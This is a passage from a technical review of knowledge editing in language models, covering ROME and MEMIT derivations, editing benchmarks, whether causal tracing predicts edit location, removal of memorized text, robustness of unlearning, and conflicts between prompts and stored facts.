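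The derivation assumes that training left W as the best fit to many pairs of keys and values. Write the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The W with the smallest squared error then satisfies

*W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ*

The edited matrix W′ must return a new value vₙ for the subject's key kₛ, and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, W′kₛ = vₙ. Solving it with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers gives

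*W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kₛᵀ*

Let C stand for K Kᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W) C = Λ kₛᵀ, and therefore

*W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹kₛ)ᵀ*

*Λ = (vₙ − W kₛ) / (kₛᵀ C⁻¹ kₛ)*

The second line follows from the constraint. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one. For any other key k, the edited layer returns

*W′k = W k + overlap × (vₙ − W kₛ)*

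*overlap = (kₛᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (kₛᵀ C⁻¹ kₛ)*

The edit pushes every output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much that output's key overlaps with the subject's key. The matrix C, the uncentered covariance of the keys, records which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues couldn't recover the keys from training, so they estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The subject's key is the average of the neuron values at the last token of its name, with the name placed after each of 50 short random texts. Gradient descent finds the new value by searching for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", to preserve the rest of what the model has learned about the tower. The new value is thus tailored to the layers above, and a successful edit partly reflects the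 power of this search.

### A case with two dimensions

Suppose W is the identity matrix, so each value equals its key. Suppose also that the old keys are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so C is a multiple of the identity and cancels out. Let the subject's key be (1, 0) and the new value (0, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 0), so its output must change by (−1, 1). Multiplying this change, written as a column, by the key, written as a row, gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that to W gives the edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

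| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an unrelated subject | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), a subject with no overlap | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The side effect grows with the overlap, and only keys at right angles to the edited one are unaffected. If the two neurons tend to be active together, the covariance C reduces the edit's effect on common keys and increases it on rare ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the overlap for (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the output becomes (0.4, 1). For (0.8, −0.6), an unusual key under that correlation, the overlap rises from 0.8 to 1.1.

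The formula also divides by kₛᵀC⁻¹kₛ, and an abnormal value of this denominator can break the model. In a case from Benz and colleagues, an edit to GPT-2 XL placed China in Antarctica. "China" is a single token and came first in the prompt, a combination earlier work had linked to collapse. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The size of the update and the denominator were both outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany, with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt, caused no such damage. A collapse like the one in the China edit is a numerical failure and provides no evidence about where the model stores the fact.

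### Writing many facts across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands at once. It gives up the exact constraint and instead minimizes the total error on old and new pairs together. The change to the matrix is

*Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

Here the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R contains the change in output that each new fact requires, and C₀ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves old facts better but stores new ones less exactly. If C₀ were the identity in the two-dimensional example, the output for the edited subject would move only halfway, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

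MEMIT also divides each edit among the layers that causal tracing highlights (layers 3–8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if placed in the residual stream at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting from layer 3, and at each step divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply one sixth of the change, the edit to layer 4 one fifth of the remainder, and so on. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

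### What a good edit has to do

Researchers judge an edit with four kinds of prompts. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, they could be:

| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The Space Needle is in the city of | "Paris" |
| Paraphrase | To see the Space Needle, you have to travel to | "Paris" |
| Specificity | Pike Place Market is in the city of | still "Seattle" |
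| Ripple effects | The country where the Space Needle stands is | "France" |

Ripple effects are the changes that editing one fact should cause in related facts. Testing for them shows whether an edit changed the fact or only a phrase, but many evaluations don't include these tests.

Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with matching prompts, to measure the other three. Their main scores compare only the probabilities of the new answer and the true one. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable, and it is specific if the true answer stays more probable for neighboring subjects. The scores below are percentages. The GPT-2 XL results come from separate edits, and the GPT-J results come from models with 10,000 edits.

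| Model and method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
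| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

ROME changes the target fact even when the prompt is reworded, and it lowers specificity by less than three points, which is close to what the storage hypothesis predicts. Fine-tuning a single layer also achieves full success, but with much worse specificity, so the outcome depends on how the weights change as well as where. GPT-J begins to degrade at 32 ROME edits. After 10,000 edits, it assigns the true answer the higher probability about half the time on every test, which is chance level.

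These edits also work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so each version needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the two directions separately. It could also mean that the edit changed only one of the ways the model retrieves the fact.

### How editing holds up in recent tests

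Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a lenient test of an edit, because a third answer may still be more probable than both. The scoring method can also change how editing methods rank. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that a multiple-choice version of CounterFact appears to favor MEMIT.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let edited models write their answers freely and had another model judge them. AlphaEdit was generally the best weight editor in their long sequences of edits. It adds a null-space projection to MEMIT, which confines the change to directions that the old keys barely use (*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, 2025). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after edits from an entire question-answering dataset, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% for success and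 55.5% for paraphrases, but only 8.6% for portability, a measure of ripple effects that includes aliases and reversed relations.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing, include its scores before editing. They also include scores for SCR, a method that retrieves the new fact and places it in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality | Portability |
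|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, sequence of edits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, sequence of edits | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, sequence of edits | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Locality is the paper's measure of specificity. By the paper's definition, an unedited model should score 100, since its answers haven't changed. It scores 15.5, so the measure probably reflects accuracy on unrelated questions, and AlphaEdit's 8.0 is a loss of about half of an already low score. With SCR, which puts the fact in the prompt, the model scores 45.3 on portability, so it can draw many of the fact's consequences. Difficult questions therefore can't be the only reason weight edits score low.

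Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact. In one setting in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, 50 MEMIT edits reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 60.7% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was 59.0% in the same setting.

Ren and colleagues propose, as a falsifiable hypothesis, that such damage comes from changes along directions in which a layer's activations normally vary very little. If activations normally vary by 0.01 along a direction, an edit that adds 0.05 is small in absolute terms but five times the normal variation. In the researchers' sequences of edits, larger distortions along these directions were associated with lower edit success for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Distortion and failure may both grow with the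 number of edits, so these correlations don't establish that distortion causes failure.

Single edits are better evidence of where a fact is stored than long sequences of edits, because damage accumulates over a sequence. But even the good single-edit results cover few of a fact's consequences.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues also used ROME to check their tracing results. They applied it at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, and the edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Tracing had identified the same region, and they took this match as confirmation that the region stores facts. But both results are averages over many facts, so they would agree even if the traced layer of a particular fact did not predict where that fact is easiest to edit.

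Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each through the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time. The strongest effects often lay outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then applied ROME to each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and measured

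*rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)*

Here p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing identifies where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite by editing that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score there was −0.13, slightly in the opposite of the predicted direction, and it was near zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

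The 94.7% figure overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between that layer and the others. This also left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and specificity scores, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a localization method that sets activations to zero, so the ceiling on the rewrite score can't fully explain their result.

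They also changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Intact prompt | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Intact prompt | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Intact prompt | Make "Spain" less probable |
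| Fact amplification | Intact prompt | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

They ran these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, the task most similar to tracing. Even there, using the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

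Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) support this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They tried every layer for each fact, then compared the best one with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On one dataset in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 0.999 with the fixed layer and 1.000 with individually chosen layers. The gaps were larger on biographies: 0.826 against 0.890 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.854 against 0.930 in Gemma3-12B. Choosing the layer by causal tracing gave only 0.689 and 0.682. If an edit had to reach a store in a different layer for each fact, a single fixed layer should do much worse.

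Some results favor tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. In the multimodal model studied in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing worked about as well as editing the last three layers on most measures (95.2% against 94.8% for success), with a larger gap on a finer-grained test of generalization (75.0% against 70.9%). These studies compare only a few choices of layer by average performance, so tracing may well identify a useful region of a model without showing which layer stores a given fact.

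### Three explanations for the mismatch

#### An edit can override a fact without changing its store

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the weights that store the original fact, because layers add their outputs together. Suppose those weights raise the score of "Seattle" by 4, and an edit in a different layer raises the score of "Paris" by 10. The model then answers "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest this to explain why ROME works at so many layers. They also find it puzzling, because later layers depend on suitable inputs from earlier ones, which should make it matter where a fact enters.

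There is some direct evidence that edited facts differ from learned ones. When Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany by editing layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, "Germany" became the top-ranked word by layer 24. Before the edit, no word associated with South Africa entered the top ten until layer 39. This single example shows that the model processes the new answer differently, but it doesn't show that the old answer is still there.

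*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial" edits, which pass the usual tests but leave the model prone to giving the original answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, every ROME edit succeeded by the usual measure, yet ROME scored between 27 and 62 on a measure of superficial editing across three sets of prompts (lower is better). Ren and colleagues similarly found that edited reasoning models often produced the new answer as the next word, then returned to the outdated fact in their written reasoning.

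#### Recall takes several stages

If recall happens in several steps, editing any of them could change the answer, and the best step to edit isn't necessarily the one where tracing finds the strongest effect. A multi-step process fits the finding that the model usually has to process a subject through several layers before it can answer.

The traced layers also depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. The effect peaked in layers 2–4 when the prompt gave the rule as a formula or a description, and in layers 13–15 when it gave a particular instance of the rule. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3 after the model was trained to follow instructions. It seems more likely that the model came to process the prompts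 differently than that the facts moved.

#### Tracing and editing test different things

Tracing measures which activations restore the old answer after noise has hidden the subject, while editing measures which weights can be changed to produce a new answer on an intact prompt. Hase and colleagues favor the view that the two methods measure different things, and warn that editing may then provide no extra support for a claim about where a fact is stored.

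Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of where a model stores information. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used a probe to pick out 16 heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. Adding a simple truthfulness direction at these heads improved the model's answers far more than adding one at random heads, which looked like strong evidence for localization. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads was enough to match training across all layers, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

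Failed edits are also ambiguous evidence about where a fact is stored. Park and Jo found that MEMIT works in diffusion models for one-token answers but breaks down for longer ones. They restored much of the performance at the same location by also optimizing the edit for partly filled-in answers, so the failures came from how the edit was trained rather than from the choice of layer.

### Evidence that would separate them

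These explanations are compatible, since an edit could override a fact whose recall takes several stages. But they predict different results in experiments that measure more than the usual edit scores.

To test whether an edit overrides a stored fact rather than rewriting it, a researcher could edit the Space Needle's city and then replace the edited layer's output at the subject with its average value. If the edit had rewritten the only copy of the fact, the model should give neither city. If the model answers "Seattle" again, other layers can supply the old fact, so the edited layer was not its only store. This result would not prove an override, because the edit could have rewritten one copy while another layer held a second.

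If a model recalls a fact in stages, editing different stages should have different side effects. Editing the stage that identifies the subject should disturb many facts about the Space Needle, such as its height and architect. Editing the stage that retrieves the city should change only that fact, while editing the stage where attention extracts the city should also affect other landmarks. CounterFact's specificity prompts keep the relation and vary the subject, so they can detect changes to other landmarks but not to the Space Needle's other attributes.

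Tracing and editing use different inputs and targets, but this explains little of the mismatch between their results. When fact forcing matched the inputs and targets, the results remained only weakly related. Restoring an activation and changing a weight could still test different things.

These tests would be easier to interpret in a model trained to store a fact in known weights. Researchers could then check whether tracing finds those weights and whether editing other weights works equally well. In ordinary models, deleting a fact is a stricter test than replacing it. Removing the stored fact should make the old answer unavailable under every prompt, while overriding it leaves the fact in the model, where it could still be recovered with another prompt.

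## Removing memorized text and facts from the weights

Researchers have studied deletion most closely with passages that a model can recite word for word. A 50-token passage gives researchers far more to score than a one-word answer, and a model is unlikely to produce it exactly unless the passage was in its training data. The experiments test whether removing weights destroys the stored passage or only stops the model from producing it.

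### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if, given the start of the passage, it continues with the exact words that followed in its training data. Recalling a fact depends less on wording. A model that has learned where the Space Needle is should answer "Seattle" to questions about the tower's location that it has never seen. A model could fail some of those questions even if it can recite an encyclopedia entry on the tower.

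Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured memorization by prompting a model with 8 to 64 tokens from a passage, generating the most probable token at every step, and counting the longest run that matched the original. A match doesn't always mean that the model memorized the text. Among passages that Pythia-6.9B reproduced even though they seemed rare in its public training data, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 17% continued a pattern such as an ordered list of numbers.

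In the basic removal experiment, called ablation, the researcher chooses some neurons or weights, removes their contribution, and measures how much the model loses of the target passage, other memorized passages, and its general ability. If it loses only the target passage, the removed parts were specific to that passage. Unlike ROME, ablation can't write in a new answer, so a successful ablation is better evidence than a successful ROME edit that the researcher chose the right neurons or weights.

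### Neurons planted in known places

Researchers normally can't check where a model stores a passage, so Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, chose the location themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of MLP neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They scored each localization method by the share of these neurons it found.

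A second benchmark applied the same methods to passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, and switched off the selected neurons. The results below are for Pythia-6.9B. For the first column of figures, 0.1% of neurons were planted and each method selected 0.1% per layer. The other columns show the effect of switching off 0.5% of neurons per layer on 500 naturally memorized passages.

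| Method | Planted neurons found | Target tokens lost | Tokens lost from other memorized passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 57.7% | 14.7% | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 32.3% | 4.9% | 0.37 |
| Activity level | 34.0% | 26.8% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a mask over all neurons at once, looking for a small set that can still produce the passage. Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, scores each neuron separately. In the smaller models, Chang and colleagues also ablated neurons one at a time and ranked them by the resulting damage. Removing the top-ranked neurons together erased less of the target than the best learned mask did.

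All the methods did far better than chance, so they find neurons that matter. But the methods that erased most of the target also did the most damage to other passages, often related ones. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method selects neurons imprecisely or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The tests with planted sentences can't show which, because each model contained only one such sentence.

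A good score on planted neurons also shows only that a method can find text that is concentrated in a few neurons. Ordinary training doesn't confine a passage this way, and the ablations suggest that it spreads passages across layers. Removing about 300 neurons spread across the layers of GPT-2 XL erased more of the target text than removing the same number from a single layer. The exception was the bottom of the model, where removal damaged all memorized text.

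### How much of a recited passage is ordinary prediction?

Any competent model can easily predict some of the words in a memorized passage. To separate these from the rest, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on nearly identical data. They inserted new passages at regular intervals into the data for one copy, the treatment model, but not into the data for the other, the control model.

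In a version with 160 million weights, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in passages that the treatment model had memorized. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the treatment model into the control model. Copying the last layer's vectors produced the right next token 85% of the time, but copying from any single place almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row. The prompt therefore doesn't create one internal state that contains the whole passage.

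They also tested whether recitation needs special weights. They gave a layer of the control model the input that the same layer receives in the treatment model, and let the control model's own weights process it. The score for each layer is

*reuse = (treatment input − neither) / (treatment output − neither)*

Each term is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorized token. If that share is 10% with neither the treatment model's input nor its output, 30% with the input and 40% with the output, the reuse is (30 − 10)/(40 − 10), or about 0.67. Reuse was above 0.5 in most layers, so weights that had never been trained on the passage produced much of the effect. It fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers, which probably hold some of the memorized information.

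Huang and colleagues concluded that verbatim memory is so intertwined with general language ability that removing it without harming the model will be very difficult. Their experiment covered only small models and a single next token, so it supports the claim that the two are intertwined better than the claim that removal will be difficult. Later work also distinguished predicting text from remembering it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) compared ways of classifying memorized text and found that the one that best matched a model's attention patterns separates passages the model guesses from passages it recalls.

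### Sorting weights by the curvature of the loss

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed a large amount of memorized text without locating any particular passage in the weights. The loss is the model's prediction error, and its curvature measures how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorized examples, but when curvature is averaged over many examples, memorization is associated with low curvature.

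Suppose a model processes 100 passages. Along one direction in the weights, the loss has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so the average is 1. Along another direction, the curvature is 20 for one memorized passage and 0 for the other 99, so the average is 0.2. The second direction is flatter on average despite its high curvature for the memorized passage, so removing the flattest directions should remove memorized text first.

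The method works on one MLP weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the vectors that enter W and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there.
2. Find the main directions among the inputs, vⱼ, and among the gradients, uᵢ. Each has a strength, μⱼ for inputs and λᵢ for gradients.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. The amount of each component is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
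4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If four components had curvature 5, 3, 1 and 1, a 60% threshold would keep the first two. The researchers applied this threshold to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23–25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They tested the edited model on 500 memorized passages from the training data and 512 famous quotations. The table gives the share that each model still reproduced exactly.

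| Model | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet uses a set of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. This kept the model from reciting similar passages but left most of the quotations intact, which suggests that the method learned to block a certain kind of text. The edited model also tended to produce nonsense when given memorized passages. Since it responded this way to those prompts in particular, it must still be able to tell them apart from others.

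The singular-value edit casts doubt on the claim that curvature is essential. It removes the weakest components of the weight matrices without using any data, yet it did about as well as the curvature edit in the 7B model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may happen to rank components similarly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the singular-value edit. The curvature method also relied on some labels, because the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

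An image classifier provided a cleaner test. It was trained with random labels on 10% of its images, and it could only reproduce those labels by memorizing them. The edit cut the share of these images that received their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share classified correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. So the model could already recognize most of these images, but the memorized labels had been overriding that ability.

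#### Which abilities suffered

The language model's perplexity rose by about 20%, so the edit wasn't harmless. The damage was also uneven across tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without it | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

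The edit thus harmed parametric memory much more than contextual memory. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, because a common fact affects the loss on many passages. But the ranking of facts by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

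The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized sums like this one, or it may do arithmetic with precise machinery that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. Memorized sums and specialized machinery would both lie in directions of low average curvature, which are rarely used but don't necessarily store memorized content.

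Curvature is also a weak guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a related measure in image generators, based on changes to the input instead of the weights. The measure could detect when a model had begun to memorize, but it did not reflect how many copies of a given image were in the training data.

### Erased, or only blocked?

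Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. One common approach trains the model to make that data less probable. If the model then fails to produce the data, the information may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but blocked. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to keep knowledge from appearing in the output instead of removing it. The weights that produce the old answer would then remain, as they can after an edit that overrides a fact.

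One way to check whether text has been removed is to vary the prompt slightly. Huang and colleagues did this after applying three unlearning methods to a small model, GPT-Neo 125M. For two of the methods, the share of 50-token passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the variants. The 56% is based on the best result from about 1,000 variants, but a model is very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens exactly by chance. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on their curvature edit. The average exact match about doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, a smaller increase than Huang and colleagues found for those two methods. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their method erases memories completely.

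#### Relearning and its control

A stricter test is to train the unlearned model briefly on other data and check whether the forgotten material returns. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, applied this test to three unlearning methods. Scores on the forget set rose for every method and dataset, even when the new text had little to do with the forgotten subject, and rose more when the text was closely related.

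This result alone doesn't prove that the information survived, because the model might have learned or inferred it from the new text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the necessary control, which is to retrain a model without the forget set and then give it the same brief training. Suppose that after this training, the unlearned model answers 60% of the questions about the forget set and the retrained model answers 5%. Most of the recovery must then come from information left in the unlearned model's weights. If the retrained model instead answers 55%, the new text supplied most of the answers.

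Even with this control, the speed of relearning does not directly measure how much information remains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the unlearning data than when it presented the same information in another format. The same model could therefore appear to have fully lost the information when retrained on one format but not on another.

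Unrelated training may bring information back by reversing the change that unlearning made, or by disturbing the weights at random until the suppression fails. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared these explanations in networks that had learned logical clauses. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, which favors reversal. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory for language models in which training on related text can also make the forgotten text more probable, because the two depend on overlapping weights. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining, where models learn most of their facts.

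#### Copying the behavior into new weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made models unlearn an ability, such as Korean or multiplication and division, and then trained a new model with random initial weights to imitate the unlearned one. The two models had similar outputs, but the new one took substantially longer to relearn the ability, most likely because the unlearned model's weights still contained part of it. These are broad abilities, so the result doesn't show that single facts survive unlearning in the same way.

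A probe could test for leftover information without retraining. If it can decode the city from the unlearned model's activations but not from those of a model that never saw the fact, the unlearned model's weights must still encode the city. The comparison rules out the possibility that the probe only infers the city from related facts.

None of these tests locates the surviving information. An ablation could destroy one of the two routes that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts and leave the other intact. Recovering the fact would then show that the erasure was incomplete, but not that the researcher had removed the wrong weights.

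## Setting the prompt against stored knowledge

When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, the model's answer shows whether it followed the prompt or the learned fact. To find out what influences the outcome, researchers keep the false claim the same and change one other feature of the prompt.

A prompt can only conflict with stored knowledge if the model knows the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". When a prompt named the wrong author of a book, the smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models almost never gave the right one. But they couldn't name the author without the false claim either, so there was no stored answer for the prompt to override. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of questions correctly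 without the false claim, so the prompt did conflict with stored knowledge.

The outcome also depends heavily on wording. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same prose lowered that share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral models. Larger models generally favored memory more often, but a result from one prompt format doesn't establish a fixed property of a model.

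### Heads that suppress the word in the prompt

Following the prompt is sometimes correct. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example of redefining pi as 500 in the prompt and asking for its first digit. The right answer is then 5, although the weights favor 3.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that contradict a stored fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", to find the attention heads that influence which answer the model gives. GPT-2 small gave the answer in the prompt, here "Google", in 96% of 10,000 cases. The researchers converted each head's output into scores for words and found several heads that promoted "Google" and two in the last layers that favored "Apple". These two heads also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its score instead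 of raising the score of "Apple".

Multiplying by five the attention that these two heads gave to "Google" raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The intervention weakens the competing word, so the model can output the stored fact without recalling it more strongly.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small had learned the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study had meant to include only facts the model had learned. With corrected data, the intervention still raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. But replacing the second sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", raised it to 49.8% without any intervention. The original prompt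 repeats the wording of the false claim, which makes copying the next word especially likely.

The results also depended on the choice of facts. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the right answer. Changing the two heads made factual answers the majority only in these two categories and one related category. In Llama 3.1 8B, interventions on the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger model uses more heads for this task or their method failed to find the right ones. Another possibility is that changing these heads affects both contextual and parametric answers, since *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a single component can contribute to both.

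### One direction that controls reliance on context

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a direction in activation space, rather than individual heads, that controls whether the model answers from the context or from stored knowledge. They added an instruction to each conflict prompt, either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow it. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the remembered answer when told to ignore the context and the context's answer when told to use it.

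The instruction takes effect in layers 12–16. Swapping these layers' attention outputs at the final token between the two versions of a prompt was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers pass on which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

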